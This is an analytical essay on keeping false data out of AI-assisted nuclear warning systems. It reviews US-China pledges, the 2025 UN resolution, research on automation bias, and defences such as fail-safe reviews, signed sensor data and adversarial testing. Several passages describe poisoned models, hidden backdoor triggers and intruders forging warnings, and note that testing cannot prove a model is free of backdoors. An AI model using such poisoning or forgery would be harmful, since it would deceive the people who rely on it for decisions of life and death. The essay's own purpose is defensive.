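In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people rather than AI should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which quotes the Lima statement and an older French and British policy. The last row of the table is based on a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent,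 reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Commitment | Operative words | Does it reach warning and intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| France and the United Kingdom, long-standing policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if an action is critical to informing the decision |
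| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Not expressly |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if a state counts warning as part of those systems |
| China and the United States, November 2026 | no major military operation "without a human being involved" | No |

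The Lima statement covers software that might launch missiles by itself, but not a person who launches them because of false data. If an intruder made American warning screens show a fake attack and the president ordered retaliation, the United States would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the statement helpful but suggests widening the discussion beyond launch decisions. One country could share its analysis of how a specific AI system might lead to escalation, and the other could comment on or correct it. Such talks could cover warning and tracking software, though neither side would want to reveal much about how its own software works.

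Section 1638 of the act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, and the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. Validating messages guards against false data only in orders sent to missile crews. The section doesn't mention warnings sent to the president, and it sets no test that a warning system must pass.

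The French and British wording goes furthest, because detecting and assessing a launch are surely critical to informing a decision. But it only requires people to be involved, and the officers at every stage could all be looking at the same forged data.

### The UN vote and the 2026 summits

The UN General Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. The resolution's preamble lists "exploitation or intrusion" and biases affecting training data among the problems that could produce misleading outputs. Yet the Assembly demanded only human control and oversight. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution does not bind states.

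States also disagree about which systems the demand covers. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the American definition of NC3 includes equipment for monitoring events, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. An early-warning satellite fits the American definition but perhaps not the Chinese one, and the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo probably fits neither.

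Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all nuclear-weapon states abstained on or voted against the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. If so, France and Britain withheld support from a text that quotes their own policy. The United States objected to "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general, but the Association thinks the same outlook explains the American vote on the nuclear resolution.

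The companion resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, so about 50 states that were willing to discuss military AI did not support the nuclear text. This may be partly because the nuclear text opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear-armed states and their allies could find harder to accept than human control. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the nuclear resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

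China and the United States took a different approach at their September 2026 summit in Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to nearly identical statements from the two governments quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

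The channel could be more useful against false data than another promise about launch decisions, because a government that saw strange readings could ask whether the other side had launched a rocket or moved its forces. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government that had found an intruder in its warning network might prefer to watch the intruder rather than report the intrusion.

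The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, when Bessent says they agreed on human involvement in major military action. They and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a declaration promising dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and the leaders announced no plans for arms-control talks.

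### Whether a person would catch the error

The pledges assume that a person in control will notice when something is wrong. That has sometimes been true. Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and officials caught the error about the Chinese ship shortly before the boarding, but nobody stopped the strike on the school in Minab.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people use a machine's advice in a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this automation bias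 levelled off among those who knew the most.

Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets were better at judging how far to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

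Timing could also explain some of the difference. The public took the survey before July 2023 and the cadets in May 2025, when many more people had used chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part.

These findings apply only loosely to warning crews. Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently than the public would. But warning crews train for their particular job, work in teams and follow procedures for questioning an alarm, all of which should help. They would also be under far more pressure than cadets answering a survey that took about 12 minutes.

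A more basic difference is that the participants could judge the aircraft for themselves before hearing the advice, while a warning officer can't see the missile and has to rely on sensors and software. If every source passes through the same compromised program, even an officer who trusts machines exactly as much as they deserve can't recognise a forged attack. An officer who rejected one report in five out of general suspicion would also reject one in five reports of real attacks.

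Better software could weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify and remove false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. The program should prevent some accidental alarms, but crews would also get less practice at rejecting them.

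American command posts held 147 conferences about possibly threatening detections in the eighteen months to June 1980, or about eight a month. If software had prevented 95% of these conferences and five crews had split the rest evenly (both figures are invented), each crew would have held about one a year.

People can also reject correct data. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

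In some cases an officer may have time to approve or reject a machine's answer, but hardly any time to investigate it. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

### Fail-safe reviews

If people can't be relied on to spot false data as it arrives, governments need to look for weaknesses beforehand. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, intended to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, argues that human control means little if leaders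 depend on assessments made by AI, or if AI leaves them too little time to do otherwise.

A review could trace an alarm from the sensor to the president and list every program, supplier and database that could change it. Reviewers might find that two supposedly independent warnings pass through the same computer, or that analysts cannot see which model produced an assessment. The review could also examine intelligence systems outside NC3, which a pledge about launch decisions would not cover.

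The main difficulty with such a review is finding qualified people and giving them access to some of a state's most secret systems. Williams points out that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The finished review would also list the systems' weaknesses, so any rival would want to steal it.

Other governments could not easily check whether a review had been thorough, since a state might announce that it had completed one but would not publish the findings that could prove it. Verification matters less here than it would for a disarmament treaty, because a state that finds and repairs a fault in its own warning system benefits even if no rival does the same.

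A stronger objection is that reviews go out of date. Reviewers might approve a model in January that its developers retrain in March, and the Pentagon already favours automated retraining in some software for missile threats. Any major retraining should therefore trigger at least a partial new review. Reviews also don't ensure that anyone will pay to fix the weaknesses they find. NORAD asked for a separate test computer before 1979 but didn't get the funding.

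### Separate software for separate sensors

A review might recommend keeping infrared and radar data separate until they reach the warning crew. Different teams would write the programs that process each type of data, train any models on different data and run the programs on different computers. An intruder would then have to corrupt both programs to create a consistent false attack. The separation would preserve the kind of independent check that exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

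The government would have to pay for two systems and keep specialists for each. It would also lose some of the advantage of merging data, since a faint infrared track and a faint radar track may be convincing only when a program compares them directly. As a compromise, it could run a merged system but give crews separate displays that bypass it. Crews would need regular practice with those displays, or they might ignore them in an emergency.

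It is hard to establish that two programs are independent. They may use the same operating system, type of chip or simulated attacks. Even programmers who work separately can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system. They ran each version on a million test cases and found that versions failed on the same cases far more often than if their errors had been independent.

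The main objection to a separate system is that it slows crews down. They need time to compare two displays, and the system does not show which is correct when the two disagree. These drawbacks are acceptable in nuclear warning, where a brief disagreement can expose a false attack. They would be harder to accept in missile defence, where the interceptor has only a few minutes to reach its target.

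### Signed data and records of origin

Engineers can make it harder to change data after it leaves a sensor by using digital signatures. The sensor holds a secret key, a long number that nobody else knows, and uses it to calculate a signature for each reading:

signature = S(secret key, reading, time, sequence number)

The receiver has a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If an intruder changes the reading, the time or the sequence number, the signature no longer matches. Military links usually encrypt data, but encryption may protect it only between two machines, whereas a signature can stay with the reading on every machine it passes through.

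Including the time in each signed reading would help against attacks like the one at Natanz, where Stuxnet replayed old readings in a loop. If the plant's sensors had signed their readings this way and the control room had checked the signatures, the old times would have exposed the loop. Signing would not have helped with the pressure sensors that the attackers may have recalibrated, because those sensors would have signed their own false readings.

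The chief objection to signed data is that the sensor itself can be deceived. A signature shows which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but a satellite photograph of an inflatable launcher would also carry a valid signature. Agahi mentions a complementary check, in which AI looks for unusual patterns that suggest a faulty sensor. This could catch many breakdowns, but it would have more trouble with a deception built from normal data.

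Signatures add little delay, so most of the difficulty is in managing the keys, which must be installed, replaced and kept secret for every satellite, radar and ground station, including those operated by allies. Older satellites may have nowhere safe to store a key. The new American low-orbit satellites should be easier to equip, since each batch will need replacing after about five years.

Designers must also decide what the software does when data fails a signature check. If it rejects the data, an expired key could hide a real attack. If it accepts the data with a warning, crews may learn to ignore the warning. No test can prove that nobody has copied a secret key, because signatures made with a stolen copy would look exactly like real ones.

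A large enough quantum computer could break many of the signature methods now in wide use. In 2024, NIST published new signature standards designed to resist such attacks, which gives designers a reason to adopt them and to make the signing method easy to replace.

Data provenance is a record of where each item came from and who or what has changed it. It can cover a report that someone writes about a photograph, which a signature on the photograph does not. Each program or analyst can add an entry that includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. An intruder who altered an old entry would have to recalculate every later hash, and anyone with an earlier copy of the record could spot the difference.

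Provenance records would help catch errors that signatures can't. With them, a reader in Moscow could have seen that the KGB's report on Greenham Common came from a newspaper, and readers of the report on the Chinese ship would have known at once that a chatbot had helped write it. After an intrusion, engineers could also use the records to find the last version of a training set made before the intruder arrived.

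But intelligence agencies need to protect their sources, and a full record of where each report came from could expose a spy or an intercepted radio link. Giving each source a code would partly solve this, because analysts could see when five reports share one source without learning what it is. Old archives have no such records, so someone would have to reconstruct them or treat the material with suspicion. A warning crew with three minutes to act will have no time to read a long source history, so software would have to summarise it, and an attacker could target that software too.

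### Testing by attack

In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to make a system fail, for example by setting out decoys, forging messages or poisoning a copy of a model. This can reveal weaknesses that random errors would never expose, such as a pattern that hides a launcher from an image model. The team can also test people by giving a crew convincing false data to see whether anyone questions it.

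Such testing needs a realistic copy of the warning system, kept apart from the live one so that test data can't reach live screens, as it did in 1979. A modern version of the $16 million test site that NORAD built afterwards would probably cost far more because it would have to imitate many satellites and programs. The testers would also need to know the system almost as well as its builders, so more people could leak its weaknesses.

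A successful test attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed one is little evidence that it has none, because there are too many possible backdoor triggers to try. A patch of eight by eight squares, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all in one position on one image would take almost 600 million years at 1,000 tests a second.

Testers don't have to try every pattern, because a backdoor may also respond to patterns that resemble its trigger. They can also work backwards from a suspected error to the trigger, as researchers do with image models. But a government shouldn't conclude from a clean result that its model has no backdoor.

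The chief objection to testing is that it could create false confidence. A general may remember that the system passed but forget which attacks the testers tried. The results would be more useful if testers reported how much access, time and money each successful attack needed. A government could then compare those figures with what a rival is likely to have.

### Agreements not to interfere

The other measures make false data harder to insert or easier to detect. Rivals could also promise not to insert it. An agreement might ban them from jamming, blinding or hacking one another's warning satellites, radars and connecting networks. A rough precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if this could create a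 risk of nuclear war.

Such an agreement would cost little, but it would require armed forces to give up a military option. American early-warning satellites also detect conventional missiles, so an opponent would have a strong reason to attack them in a conventional war. The chief objection is therefore that the promise would be hardest to keep in a war, when it would be most valuable. The parties would also have to say which systems the agreement protected, and a detailed list could help an attacker find them.

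States could detect some violations, such as a laser aimed at a satellite, but verifying restraint inside computer networks would be much harder. No government would let a rival search its warning computers for hidden code. A government that found an intruder itself might not be able to tell who was responsible or whether the aim was to spy or to change data. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer than one that allowed spying, but states that depend on espionage would be less likely to sign it.

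An agreement would also make any violation more alarming, just as an intruder in a purely nuclear centre is more alarming than one in a shared centre. In the earlier invented example, finding an intruder in a shared centre raised the chance of a planned nuclear strike from 1% to only 3%, because 30% of rivals with no nuclear plan would also break in. If an agreement cut that 30% to 3%, the same discovery would raise the chance to 23%.

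The agreement would prevent nine out of ten intrusions by rivals with no nuclear plan, but a government that discovered one of the remaining intrusions would have more reason to fear a nuclear attack. It would need a quick way to ask for an explanation and a reason to believe the answer. The US and China could ask through their channel for AI incidents if they agreed that a suspected intrusion into a warning system counts as an incident.
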